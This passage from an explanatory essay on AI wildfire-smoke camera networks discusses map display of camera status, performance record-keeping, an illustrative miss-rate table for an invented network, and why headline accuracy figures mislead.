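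The treatment of missing data is more worrying. If a camera's record has no timestamp, the map assumes that the camera is online, as ALERTCalifornia warns its developers. The colour of a line on the map shows the age of the latest image, but only after the user hovers over the camera or selects it. For fire watch, a missing timestamp should count as a failure until somebody shows otherwise, though the map's assumption may be reasonable for general use and other software may catch the fault.

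A safer display would label each camera "watching", "watching outside tested conditions" or "not watching". Beside "watching", it could show how far to trust the absence of an alert, for example "No smoke detected. View clear to 20 km. In tests, 8 of 100 visible fires raised no alert within ten minutes." The map should mark any filter that hides detections, and the software should log who set it.

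### The record behind the alerts

The owner needs a separate record of the system's performance, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from the alerts. An operator may never read this record. Nuclear plants under the older fire rules already have a general obligation of this kind. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, a plant should keep a current, auditable record of all changes to its fire protection programme, analyse how each change affects the programme, and show the record to NRC inspectors on request. Wildfire networks could voluntarily do the same.

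Software can collect part of the record automatically. ALERTCalifornia's *Condor AI Detection* describes a function that requests new detections every minute and stores them for later queries. But a log of detections can't include the fires the detector missed. To find those, the owner has to compare the log with dispatch records, satellite detections and reports from crews. Emergency calls alone aren't enough. A Cal Fire battalion chief told the Los Angeles Times (*Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, 2026) that crews had occasionally put out a fire that nobody ever called 911 about.

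The record should also give the denominator of every percentage. According to All Things FirstNet, California's system detected more than 1,200 fires in its first season and beat 911 callers more than 30 percent of the time. Firehouse reports that in 2024 the system detected 22 percent of fires before the 911 call in the area where the state is responsible for fire protection. Pano AI says that it alerted on 735 vegetation fires in 2025 and gave the first known alert more than half of the time. The 22 percent appears to be a share of all fires in the area, the other two figures appear to be shares of the fires that the system detected, and none of the three is a miss rate. The figures therefore do not show that California's system got worse or that Pano AI's is twice as good.

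A performance statement for the invented network could fit on half a page:

| Item | Statement for April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use | First alert for wildfire smoke, 60 cameras, detector version 4.2 |
| Threshold | Image score of 0.31, the 20th-lowest of 199 stored fires, for a target of at most 10% missed; approved by the fire chief on 2 March |
| Fires missed | 12 of 150 independent test fires had no alert within ten minutes of visible smoke: 8% (95% interval 4 to 14%) |
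| By smoke type | Smoke only, 11 of 112; smoke and flame, 1 of 38 |
| By distance | Under 10 km, 3 of 90; 10 to 30 km, 9 of 60 |
| By light | Day, 7 of 118; night, 5 of 32 |
| By weather | Clear, 6 of 121; haze, 6 of 29; fog and snow, no test fires |
| Time to detection | Half of the 150 fires within three minutes, 92% within ten |
| False alarms | 0.25 per camera per day before analysts' checks, 0.005 after; worst day, 140 across the network |
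| Detector and analyst together | 16 of the 150 fires missed or dismissed: 11% (95% interval 6 to 17%) |
| Last recalibration | 1 July, using the quarter's 1,530 checked alerts |
| Return the watch to a person if | No new frame for three minutes, landmarks at 10 km not visible, snow on the ground, or more than 20 alerts waiting |

The test hasn't shown that the system meets the 10 percent target. The overall miss rate looks acceptable, but its interval extends to 14 percent. The detector missed 15 percent of fires at 10 to 30 km, compared with about 3 percent of nearby fires. At night it missed 16 percent, but the test included only 32 night fires and the interval is 5 to 33 percent. The owner should collect data on more night fires before deciding whether night needs its own threshold.

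The groups overlap because a fire can be distant, obscured by haze and burning at night. A reader therefore can't multiply these rates to predict the result for such a fire. The statement should include the counts for the most important combinations, even when they are too small to give a useful rate.

The row for the detector and analyst together matters most to anyone who depends on the final alert. The owner would measure it by replaying the test fires in the analysts' ordinary queue. The analysts dismissed four fires that the detector had found, which raised the miss rate from 8 to 11 percent. A supplier who quotes the detector's miss rate with the analysts' false alarm rate would combine the best figure from each stage.

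The recalibration date matters for the frequencies that operators see, but it doesn't affect the threshold here, which applies to the raw image score. The recalibration record should also include the reliability diagram with error bars. Lane recommends plotting each bin at its mean score because a marker at the centre of the bin can mislead.

The last row works only if a person is available. In a plant, the statement should include who takes over the fire watch and how quickly. In wildfire country there may be no lookout to call, and the statement should then record that the area is unwatched and that the fire agency has been told.

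### How "95 percent accurate" misleads

Accuracy is the share of images, with or without smoke, that a detector classifies correctly. Suppose two detectors are both 95 percent accurate on a test of 1,000 images, 100 of which show smoke. One could miss 50 of the smoke images and raise no false alarms, while the other finds all the smoke but raises false alarms on 50 of the 900 clear images.

A buyer who sees only that figure would think the two detectors are equally good, although one misses half the smoke images. A safety manager may read it as a 5 percent miss rate, which is a tenth of that detector's actual rate. And if the 100 smoke images came from five fires, neither result is much help in predicting how a detector will perform in the next fire.

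If a detector has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, only about one raw alarm in 250 would be real on the example network of 1,000 cameras. An operator told that this detector is "95 percent accurate" is likely to expect 95 of 100 alarms to be real. An operator who expected that would soon conclude that the system was broken, and might stop checking its alarms.

Ranadive, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* that a detector built by the company Alchera was 91.6 percent accurate on 41,134 images. It found 89.6 percent of the smoke images and had a false alarm rate of 7.5 percent, and 82.9 percent of its alarms were real. If the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same on the example network, accuracy would rise slightly, to 92.5 percent, but the share of raw alarms that were real would fall to about 0.25 percent, or one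 in 400.

The same paper's field results are more useful than its accuracy figure. During two months of live use in 2022, the system detected 60.5 percent of 869 smoke events within a minute and 86.9 percent within five. The paper reports that the system eventually detected the remaining events, about 114, but gives no upper limit on how long that took. A fire chief would want to know whether it was six minutes or sixty. Ranadive and colleagues also don't explain how they compiled the list of events. If it came largely from the system's own detections, it would be unsurprising that the system detected all of them.
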